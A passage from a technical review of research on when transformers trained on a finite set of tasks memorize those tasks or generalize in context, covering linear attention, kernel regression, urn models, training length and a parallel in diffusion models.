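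Adding rare chains in this set-up also reduces the data for each one. When Yan and colleagues kept the amount of data per rare chain constant, the switch disappeared over the range they could test. Making the network up to sixteen times as wide, or training it for longer, only delayed the switch. They conclude that the amount of data per task, rather than capacity, causes the switch. This fits the race at the first threshold, since a network memorizes a chain slowly when the chain rarely appears in training. Their results don't rule out a capacity limit at higher task counts than they could test.

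Their networks also memorized the common chains while generalizing to new ones. The two abilities depended on nearly separate directions in the networks' internal vectors. Removing the directions associated with the common chains eliminated all of the network's gain from context on those chains, but only 13% of its gain on new chains. Removing the other set eliminated nearly all of the gain on new chains and 2% of the gain on common ones. In Gibson and colleagues' experiments, every chain was equally common, so one strategy could dominate the whole network. When tasks differ in frequency, a network can be past the threshold for some tasks and not for others.

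## Thresholds computed exactly in simplified models

Nobody can calculate in advance what training will do to a full transformer, which is one reason its learning speed and capacity are hard to tell apart. In some simpler models, researchers can calculate the trained model's error for any number of tasks. Thresholds appear in these models too, although none includes a penalty for the length of the memorizing predictor's table.

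### Linear attention

Lu, Letey and colleagues (2025), in *Asymptotic theory of in-context learning by linear attention*, solved the regression problem for a single attention layer. An ordinary attention layer passes its similarity scores through an exponential function to turn them into positive weights that sum to one. Linear attention uses the scores directly. For a new input **x**, the model's prediction is essentially

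prediction = (*d*/*C*) · Σᵢ *y*ᵢ (**x**ᵀ Γ **x**ᵢ).

The *d* × *d* matrix Γ contains nearly all the trainable weights. With the paper's input scaling, the vector (*d*/*C*) · Σᵢ *y*ᵢ**x**ᵢ equals the hidden vector **w** on average. The model therefore makes a rough estimate of **w** from the context, corrects it with Γ and applies the result to the new input.

The prediction is linear in Γ, so training the model is an ordinary regression problem with about *d*² unknowns. A formula gives the solution directly, without gradient descent. Lu and colleagues calculated the error of this solution in the limit where *d* is very large and three ratios stay fixed:

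- *C*/*d*, because estimating a vector with *d* components takes on the order of *d* examples;
- *T*/*d*, because estimating how the task vectors vary in *d* directions takes on the order of *d* tasks;
- *n*/*d*², where *n* is the number of training sequences, because Γ has about *d*² entries.

They measure generalization by the error on new tasks minus the error on training tasks. This gap is zero for ridge regression, which makes no use of the list of training tasks. When the context and the training set are both very large, the gap for linear attention is

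(1 − *T*/*d*) · (1 + *c* · σ² / (1 + σ²)) if *T* is below *d*, and zero if *T* is above *d*.

Here σ² is the noise variance and *c* is *n*/*d*² divided by *C*/*d*. The first factor arises because fewer than *d* task vectors cannot span all *d* dimensions, so training gives Γ no information about the directions they leave out. With *T* = *d*/2, half of a new task vector's squared length lies, on average, in those directions, and the model misses that half. Once *T* reaches *d*, the training tasks cover every direction and the gap closes.

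The change is smoother with shorter contexts. The gap starts to fall sharply at around *T* = *d* and then shrinks in proportion to *d*/*T*, so having ten times as many tasks cuts it to about a tenth. The memorizing predictor's gap falls far more slowly, because the number of stored vectors needed to cover the space grows exponentially with *d*. Some steps of the derivation are not rigorous, but simulations with *d* of 100 or more agreed with the formulas.

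### Why transformers need thousands of tasks per dimension

In the 12-layer transformers of the 2023 experiment, the threshold also grew in proportion to *d*, but it was about 2,048 tasks per dimension instead of one. The main reason is that linear attention cannot implement the memorizing predictor, which weights each stored vector by an exponential function of its squared error. Linear attention can only add up the examples and multiply the sum by a matrix, Γ. This matrix can reflect how the training vectors vary in each direction, but it cannot store the individual vectors.

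The transition at *T* = *d* is therefore not a switch between two available solutions. When *T* < *d*, the model "memorizes" only in the sense that it ignores directions the training tasks never used. More data cannot push the model towards memorizing when *T* > *d*, so it never shows transience there. A transformer can still store individual vectors when *T* is well above *d*, so its threshold can be much higher.

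Lu and colleagues also trained a small nonlinear transformer with two blocks. Its gap depended on *T*/*d* similarly for *d* = 20, 40 and 80, and approached zero at a ratio below one. By contrast, the 2023 base model still memorized at eight tasks per dimension. The amount of data may explain the difference. The small transformer trained on a fixed set of 10 · *d*² sequences, which is 64,000 for *d* = 80, whereas the base model trained on 128 million. The small transformer's MLP layers were also only *d* + 1 units wide, which left little capacity to store a table of tasks.

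Training on a fixed set can also cause double descent. In linear attention without weight decay, the error on both kinds of task peaks when *n* is about *d*², where the model has just enough weights to fit every training target, and then falls again. In several transformers, the peak also moved roughly in proportion to *d*². Lu and colleagues do not expect double descent when every training step uses new sequences, as in most threshold experiments.

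### Nonlinear tasks

In linear regression, the number of directions to cover equals the number of inputs. Gu, Xu and Zdeborová (2026), in *In-context Learning of Single-index Targets*, studied a nonlinear problem in which it can be much larger. The targets are

*y* = *g*(**a** · **x** / √*d*) + noise.

All tasks share the same function *g* and differ only in the direction **a**. In the experiments, the linear part of *g* contributed three quarters of the signal's variance and the quadratic part contributed one quarter.

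The paper compares two models, one that applies a nonlinear step before linear attention and one that applies it after. The kernel learner expands each input into *D* fixed features, including squares and products of its coordinates, and then applies linear attention to them. A 32-dimensional input gives 559 features, so the attention matrix has about 312,000 entries. The feature learner applies linear attention to the raw inputs, which takes a matrix of 1,024 entries, and then learns a function that turns the single resulting number into a prediction.

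Gu and colleagues calculated the errors of both models with the replica method, a technique from statistical physics for averaging over random data. The method is not rigorous, but its predictions closely matched training runs. The table gives results for 24 tasks and contexts of 1,024 examples. Errors are scaled so that a model that always predicts zero has an error of 1.

| Model | Training sequences | Error on training tasks | Error on new tasks |
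|---|---|---|---|
| Feature learner | 36,864 | 0.061 | 0.421 |
| Kernel learner | 36,864 | 0.088 | 0.675 |
| Feature learner | 1,200,000 | 0.046 | 0.354 |
| Kernel learner | 1,200,000 | 0.037 | 0.657 |

With plenty of data, the kernel learner does better than the feature learner on the training tasks but much worse on new ones. Even with unlimited sequences, its calculated error on new tasks is still 0.67, compared with 0.36 for the feature learner. Both models saw the same 24 tasks, which amount to 0.75 per dimension for the feature learner but only 0.04 in the kernel learner's larger feature space. The relevant ratio in the kernel learner's equations is *T*/*D*, so the kernel learner should need on the order of *D* tasks, rather than *d*, to handle new tasks fully.

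The larger feature space also requires longer contexts. Gu and colleagues prove that, with unlimited tasks and data, the kernel learner needs on the order of *d* examples to recover the linear part of *g* and *d*² to recover the quadratic part. The feature learner needs only on the order of *d* examples to recover both. These results extend the *T*/*d* rule to nonlinear tasks, but they are of little use for explaining transience, because neither model can implement the memorizing predictor.

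### Memorizing as a more detailed version of generalizing

Turnbull and Simon solved a model that can memorize, using kernel regression, which learns only how much weight to give each of a fixed set of functions of the input. Because training doesn't change these functions, the model does no feature learning. It also has no attention and takes in the whole context as one long list of numbers.

According to an established theory of kernel regression, any target function is a sum of components, and each component's eigenvalue determines how much data the model needs to learn it. For the kernels that Turnbull and Simon studied, components of low polynomial degree have the largest eigenvalues, so the model learns them first. The target here is the memorizing predictor, which the model learns in three phases.

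1. The component of degree 1 applies the average of the training vectors to the new input and ignores the examples.
2. The main component of degree 3 multiplies the new input by the sum of the *y*ᵢ**x**ᵢ, which is the same estimate of **w** that linear attention uses. The model learns it after about *C*²*d*²/2 sequences, or around 8,000 with the *d* and *C* of the 2023 experiment.
3. Components of degree 5, 7 and above pull the estimate towards individual training vectors.

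The strength of these memorizing components depends on higher-order statistics of the task set, such as skewness (asymmetry) and kurtosis. These statistics are zero for a normal distribution, so the generalizing predictor lacks the memorizing components. Ridge regression is therefore approximately the memorizing predictor cut off after degree 3. On this account, a network that generalizes is underfitting, and transience occurs when it later learns the remaining components.

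The cut-off version only roughly approximates ridge regression when contexts are short. It recovers about *C* / (*C* + *d* + 1) of the true task vector, which is 96% for 96 examples and *d* = 3 but only 63% for 15 examples and *d* = 8.

#### Comparison with simulations

For *d* = 5, seven examples and 16 tasks, the predicted errors matched those of kernel regression for up to 50,000 sequences. The model had not started to memorize by then, and exact kernel regression takes too much compute with more sequences, so Turnbull and Simon switched to random-feature networks, which have a frozen first layer and approximate a kernel. With *d* = 4 and eight tasks, the error on new tasks was lowest after roughly a million sequences, once the network had learned the degree-3 component. The error rose again after about 10 million, as the degree-5 component grew. Most of these experiments used a kernel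 designed to leave out components irrelevant to the task, because an ordinary kernel would have needed even more data.

In another experiment, Turnbull and Simon set *d* to 8 and trained random-feature networks on 1 to 1,024 tasks. The networks followed the memorizing predictor up to four tasks, then moved towards ridge regression and levelled off at around 64 tasks. The researchers stopped training once the networks had learned the degree-3 component, and estimated that memorizing would have taken at least a hundred times as many sequences. The improvement up to 64 tasks therefore reflects how evenly the tasks cover the eight directions, as in linear attention. The threshold in the 2023 experiment looks similar but has a different cause.

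How evenly the training tasks are spread can matter more than how many there are. For *d* = 3, Turnbull and Simon chose four task vectors that averaged zero and had equal variance in every direction. A random-feature network trained on these four tasks solved new tasks almost perfectly and had not begun to memorize after a billion sequences.

The number of tasks, *T*, thus has two effects. A few tasks per dimension are enough to cover the space fairly evenly, which makes generalizing possible. Shrinking the memorizing components takes many more, because the higher-order statistics of a random task set fall only in proportion to 1/√*T*. Going from 64 tasks to 16,384 reduces them by a factor of 16. Linear attention shows only the first effect and a transformer shows both, which helps explain why transformers keep memorizing long after *T* has passed the dimension *d*.

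The theory's weakness is that its model differs from the networks it is meant to explain. Turnbull and Simon have not proved the approximation they use to find the components, though it agreed with numerical checks. Kernel regression also memorizes far more slowly than a transformer. The main evidence that the theory applies to transformers is their experiment with 256 tasks, in which reducing the kurtosis of the task set delayed memorization. That experiment supports the predicted order of learning, but not any particular threshold.

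### A formula for the threshold

Cagnetta and Christensen derive a threshold from two amounts of data in the urn problem, which they call a random topic model. They calculate one of these, the amount needed to start memorizing, for an ideal Bayesian learner that knows how many urns there are and that all proportions are equally likely, but not what each urn contains.

Before it sees any training sequences, this learner makes the same predictions as the generalizing predictor, because it has only the current context to use. As training data accumulates, it learns the contents of the urns and its predictions become more like the memorizing predictor's. It generalizes at first because it has too little data about each urn to do better. It has no preference for short programs and doesn't choose between two hypotheses.

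A transformer does not start out with the generalizing predictor, so Cagnetta and Christensen also estimate how much data it needs to learn that rule. Adding one to each count and rescaling is a linear operation on the *m* counts, and a general linear operation of this kind has about *m*² parameters. Estimating them from *B* balls adds about *m*²/(2*B*) nats to the loss per ball. The rule is useful once this error is smaller than the gain *G*, which is how much the rule lowers the loss per ball compared with guessing all types equally. The two amounts of data are therefore

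generalizing: *B* ≈ *m*² / (2*G*)

memorizing: *B* ≈ *T* · *m*.

The first does not depend on the number of urns, while the second grows in proportion to it. They are equal at

*T* ≈ *m* / (2*G*).

Well above this task count, a network generalizes first and begins to memorize later. The interval between the two widens as urns are added.

For example, with 32 types of ball and sequences of 128 balls, *G* is about 0.23 nats. Generalizing should begin at around 2,200 balls, or 17 sequences. With 512 urns, memorizing should begin at around 16,400 balls, or 128 sequences. The threshold is about 69 urns. Each change is gradual, so these figures indicate only its approximate scale.

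#### How well transformers match it

In one-layer transformers, the loss on new urns first fell at a data size that did not depend on the number of urns. When Cagnetta and Christensen rescaled the data size by *m*²/*G*, the early parts of the curves coincided for different numbers of urns, ball types and balls per sequence, without any fitted constants. The loss on new urns rose again once the balls outnumbered the urns' parameters. For the first comparison, they used the lowest loss on new urns from each run, so it measures the network's best generalization rather than its final performance.

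The number of samples the transformers needed grew only in proportion to the number of urns, as it does for the ideal learner. A classical method that recovers the urns' contents from how often pairs of ball types occur together needs a number of samples that grows with the square of the number of urns.

The estimate for generalizing is less secure than the one for memorizing because it assumes that the learner fits a linear function of the counts, and a transformer isn't restricted to such functions. Cagnetta and Christensen appeal to simplicity bias to justify this assumption, but acknowledge that they have not proved that the argument applies to a trained transformer. The theory therefore still assumes that the network fits simple functions first.

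#### One task per parameter

For long sequences and many ball types, *G* approaches 0.42, which puts the threshold at about 1.2 urns per ball type. As in linear attention, this is close to one task per free parameter of a task. Some transformers begin to generalize near the same ratio. In regression with *d* = 8, Carroll and colleagues' networks began to approach ridge regression at 6 to 16 tasks. Gibson and colleagues found that induction heads form above about 94 chains, each with 90 free parameters.

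This agreement may be partly a coincidence. Gibson and colleagues doubled their threshold by slowing one circuit, and Park and colleagues raised theirs sixteenfold by widening the network. Neither change affects the number of tasks per parameter, so something besides that ratio must help determine where a transformer begins to generalize.

### Consequences for the Bayesian and kinetic accounts

The urn calculation confirms one part of the hierarchical Bayesian model, that the penalty for memorizing grows with the number of tasks. Cagnetta and Christensen attribute this penalty to error in estimating the urns' contents rather than to program length. Their theory does not count training steps, so it cannot replace the part of the Bayesian model that describes slow learning.

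Kernel regression also does not require assuming that memorizing and generalizing are rival solutions. Turnbull and Simon obtain transience from a single function that becomes more detailed as data accumulates. Wurgaft and colleagues' weighted average of the memorizing and generalizing predictors could still describe such a network's outputs well, because once it had partly learned the memorizing components, its predictions would fall between those of the two predictors. A good fit to the average is therefore not evidence that the network contains two separate solutions.

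The same model supports the kinetic claim that learning speed determines which solution comes first, since the eigenvalues amount to learning speeds. It leaves out the other half of the claim, that learning one solution slows the other. In kernel regression, no component blocks another, and the final solution does not depend on random starting weights. Linear attention as Lu and colleagues train it also has a single solution for a given data set, so neither model can reproduce the split between otherwise identical transformers near the threshold. Explaining that split still requires competition between parts of the network during training.

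The memorizing predictor is not available to linear attention or the two models of Gu and colleagues, so they can produce a transition without a complexity penalty or competition between predictors. These models isolate a condition that the Bayesian and kinetic accounts assume, that the training tasks vary in enough directions for a general method to be learnable from them.

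## Whether the threshold is permanent or moves with longer training

The theories disagree most about what would happen if training never stopped. In both Bayesian accounts, a network should eventually memorize any finite set of tasks, so longer training would raise any measured threshold. A capacity limit would make the threshold permanent, because a network that cannot represent the memorizing predictor will never learn it.

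### Four times as much training

Raventós and colleagues tested whether longer training moves the threshold of their small model, which lies at about 2^11.5 tasks. They trained the model for 500,000 steps and, in separate runs, for 2 million steps, or about a billion sequences. Below the threshold, the distance to ridge regression fell early in training, then rose as the network began to memorize. Above the threshold, the distance fell throughout, and the curves closely resembled those of a network that received a new task with every sequence. Quadrupling the training left the threshold between 2^11 and 2^12 tasks.

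Raventós and colleagues also recorded when each network came closest to ridge regression. Up to 2^10 tasks, the time to reach this point grew as about *T*^0.47, where *T* is the number of tasks, so doubling the number of tasks multiplied the time by about 1.4. If this pattern had continued, a network trained on 2^12 tasks would have taken about 1.9 times as long to reach it as one trained on 2^10. Instead, the networks trained on more than 2^10 tasks were still approaching ridge regression after 2 million steps. They infer that training works differently on the two sides of the threshold, and that too little training does not fully explain why the networks above it had not turned away from ridge regression.

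The result is strong evidence against a threshold that rises steadily with longer training. If the turning point had followed *T*^0.47 at every task count, four times as much training would have raised the threshold about 19-fold, to roughly 55,000 tasks. A slower rise is still possible, because the experiment located the threshold only to within a factor of two. It could have missed a rise if the turning point grew faster than *T*² at high task counts.

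The learning rate, which sets the size of each change to the weights, complicates the results of the long runs. It peaked after 250,000 steps and then fell linearly to zero. The last tenth of the run contributed only about 1% of the learning rate summed over all steps, so any slow drift towards memorizing would have almost stopped by then. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge this.

They also checked whether networks above the threshold had found the same solution as networks trained on unlimited tasks. They averaged the weights of one network of each kind and measured the averaged network's training loss, which tends to be high when the two networks have settled in different regions of weight space. The loss barely rose when the finite set had about 2^13 tasks or more, but it rose a lot with fewer. Networks well above the threshold therefore seem to learn the general solution. The test cannot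 show whether they would later leave it, because the memorizing solution may lie in a region they have not yet reached.

### Moving closer to both predictors

Wurgaft and colleagues dispute the claim that networks above the threshold only become more like the generalizing predictor. In their regression experiments with 256 and 512 tasks, the networks moved closer to both the generalizing and memorizing predictors during 100,000 steps of training. They approached the memorizing predictor faster, so their distance from the generalizing predictor relative to the memorizing one kept rising.

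A small example with invented numbers illustrates how this can happen. Suppose that the two predictors are 10 units apart.

| Point in training | Distance to generalizing predictor | Distance to memorizing predictor | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 8 | 12 | 0.30 |
| Later | 4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| Later still | 6 | 4 | 0.60 |

Between the first two rows, both distances halve. The network starts 4 units closer to the generalizing predictor than to the memorizing one and ends 2 units closer, so its relative distance rises from 0.30 to 0.40. A network early in training is far from both predictors and can approach both at once by learning what they have in common. By the second row, the distances add up to 10, which places the network on the straight line between the predictors. From there, it can approach one only by moving away from the other. The distance to ridge regression can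 therefore fall steadily while the network drifts towards memorizing.

Wurgaft and colleagues' result does not test the 2023 claim under comparable conditions, although they call it a refutation. Their networks were trained on 12.8 million sequences, against about a billion in the long runs of Raventós and colleagues, so the networks may have been at an earlier stage of training. With a few hundred tasks, they may also have been below the threshold as Raventós and colleagues define it. A rising relative distance may also level off before it reaches 0.5. Wurgaft and colleagues think the distance to ridge regression would eventually start to rise at every task count they examined, but this is an extrapolation.

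### Long runs and early plateaus

Their long runs on urns are better evidence that some thresholds are temporary. The networks trained on 256 and 512 urns eventually switched to memorizing, but only after the standard 100,000 steps.

But those runs used a falling learning rate. With a constant learning rate, relative distance rose along an S-shaped curve that could level off well below 1, most clearly with 256 tasks. The hierarchical Bayesian model doesn't predict this plateau, because its weight on the memorizing predictor approaches 1 whenever that predictor has the lower loss.

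Wurgaft and colleagues loosely compare training to random search methods that have a temperature. At a constant temperature, random fluctuations keep moving the search away from the best solution, while slow cooling makes it much more likely to settle there. The learning rate may play a similar role in training. When Wurgaft and colleagues lowered it in proportion to one over the square root of the step number, some networks in both the urn and regression experiments followed the predicted curve more closely.

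The improvement depended on the length of the run and of the warm-up, the initial period in which the learning rate rises from zero. A schedule that worked in a shorter run could lead to a plateau in a longer one. In regression, the schedule worked with a warm-up of 500 steps but failed with one of 5,000. In the usual form of this schedule, the learning rate after *W* warm-up steps is proportional to √(*W*/*n*) at step *n*, so the longer warm-up also leaves it about three times as high for the rest of the run. If Wurgaft and colleagues used that form, the failure may be another effect of a high learning rate.

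Such plateaus could produce a permanent threshold in a network with plenty of capacity. In the free energy formula, the number of samples *n* determines how much weight a Bayesian learner gives to lower loss relative to simplicity. A network with a constant learning rate keeps fluctuating by about the same amount, which corresponds loosely to a fixed *n*. On this analogy, more training would not push a settled network towards memorizing, and the threshold would move only if the learning rate changed.

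This cannot explain the result of Raventós and colleagues, because their learning rate fell to zero. Their runs have the opposite problem, since a network whose learning rate falls too quickly can stop changing before it reaches the better solution.

### Why might a network never start memorizing?

Carroll and colleagues consider four explanations for why their networks never left ridge regression at 362 or more tasks, and reach no firm conclusion.

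One is a lack of capacity. Memorizing can achieve a lower loss than ridge regression only if the network approximates the memorizing predictor well enough. Capacity may play some part, but cutting the layer widths to a quarter lowered the threshold only slightly. The 362 vectors contain only 2,896 numbers, and the main network has over 900 weights for each number, so storage is unlikely to be the bottleneck. The network must also compare the context with every stored vector, and a limit on that computation is harder to rule out.

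The threshold might also reflect too little training, since the turning point came later as tasks were added. But if the trend from 64 to 128 tasks continued, a network trained on 362 tasks would reach its turning point after about 30,000 steps, a fifth of the way through its training. Too little training can explain the threshold only if the delay suddenly grows much more steeply, as it would near a capacity limit.

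The network may also lose plasticity and become harder to change as it trains. Near the threshold, the turning point roughly coincides with the late fall in every network's estimated LLC, which may reflect many internal weights collapsing to zero. A network that has not begun to memorize by then may no longer be able to. Carroll and colleagues offer only this rough match in timing as support, and they did not test whether preventing the collapse would restore memorizing.

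The last explanation is that gradient descent does not follow the Bayesian posterior. Carroll and colleagues suggest that the training may be non-Bayesian, rather than the in-context learning. This explanation leaves the cause of the discrepancy open. It could be random fluctuations at a high learning rate, or a region of high loss between the two solutions that gradient descent cannot cross.

### A similar pattern in diffusion models

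Image generators also generalize before they memorize. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, then generates new ones by starting with pure noise and removing it step by step. If it minimized its training loss perfectly, it would reproduce its training images, just as a transformer would become the memorizing predictor. Each training image corresponds roughly to one of the transformer's training tasks.

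In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained a network with 4 million weights on sets of 128 to 32,768 small greyscale photographs of faces. The generated images reached their best quality after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the set. Near-copies of training photographs appeared later, after about 300 steps per photograph, or about 300,000 steps for 1,024 photographs and 2.5 million for 8,192. The two times are equal at around 330 photographs, and the gap widens as the set grows.

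Each step used 512 photographs, so at 300 steps per photograph the model had seen each one about 150,000 times. Bonnaire and colleagues tested whether memorization requires a fixed number of repetitions by also training models on the whole set at every step. The delay before memorization still grew in proportion to the size of the set. Since each of these steps showed the model every photograph once, larger sets required more repetitions of each photograph.

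Doubling the network's width roughly halved both times, so they still crossed at about the same number of photographs. A wider network can therefore learn faster without shifting the threshold, if both solutions speed up equally. In Park and colleagues' Markov chain experiments, however, widening the network raised the threshold.

Bonnaire and colleagues also describe a permanent limit that depends on the model. Beyond some number of images, the model can no longer represent them all, and it never memorizes however long it trains. The evidence for this limit in the face experiments is indirect. When they trained for three and then eight times as long as the model needed to generalize, the number of photographs required to prevent copying rose each time. They expect that number to converge eventually on the permanent limit. With 32,768 photographs, the model showed little overfitting after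 11 million steps, but that run was too short to distinguish a permanent limit from a delay, because the rule of 300 steps per photograph predicts copying only from about 9.8 million steps.

The limit is clearer in a simplified model that they solved mathematically, a network whose first layer stays frozen at random values. As in kernel regression, eigenvalues determine how fast the network learns each component of the solution. If *N* is the number of training examples and *F* the number of random features in the first layer, their formula implies that the time to memorize is roughly proportional to

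*N* / (1 − √(*N*/*F*))²

for *N* below *F*. When *N* is much smaller than *F*, the time grows in proportion to *N*, as it did with the photographs. At a quarter of *F*, memorizing takes 4 times as long as a straight line would predict, and at 81% of *F* it takes 100 times as long. Above *F*, the network cannot memorize the examples, although some overfitting remains.

Close to the limit, this expression grows as 1/(*F* − *N*)². Gibson and colleagues fitted a curve with nearly the same exponent to their transformers, which put the second threshold near 7,000 chains, and they note the parallel with diffusion models. The similar exponents may be a coincidence, since the two systems have little else in common. The full formula also contains a small constant that keeps the time finite at *N* = *F*. Even so, the solved model shows that a capacity limit can drastically slow memorizing before the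 network reaches it. The long runs on urns, in which networks memorized more slowly than predicted, would then be consistent with a permanent threshold at some higher task count.

### An experiment to separate the explanations

Longer training alone cannot prove that a threshold is permanent, because however long the run, the network might start memorizing after it ends. A more informative test would start with a network that already memorizes a task set above the threshold and then continue ordinary training. One way to produce such a network is to train it on 128 tasks until it memorizes them and then add tasks in small steps. Carroll and colleagues' nested task sets would suit this well. Another way is to give the network the identity of the task each sequence comes from, as Gibson and colleagues did to speed up memorizing, and then gradually withdraw that information.

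| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Too little capacity | The network cannot keep its loss below that of ridge regression, even at a low learning rate |
| Too little training | The network keeps memorizing, and networks trained from scratch eventually do the same |
| Lost plasticity | The network keeps memorizing, but networks that have generalized for a long time cannot switch |
| Fluctuations from a high learning rate | The network returns to ridge regression at a high learning rate but keeps memorizing at a low one |

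If the researchers added the tasks gradually, a failure to memorize the larger set would be hard to interpret, because the network might have lost plasticity along the way. A second experiment could measure that loss separately by training networks on unlimited tasks for different lengths of time, then switching them all to a fixed set of 64 tasks. Carroll and colleagues' networks memorized a set of that size easily when they started from scratch. If lost plasticity is the cause, networks that switch late should memorize the set more slowly than those that switch early, or not at all.
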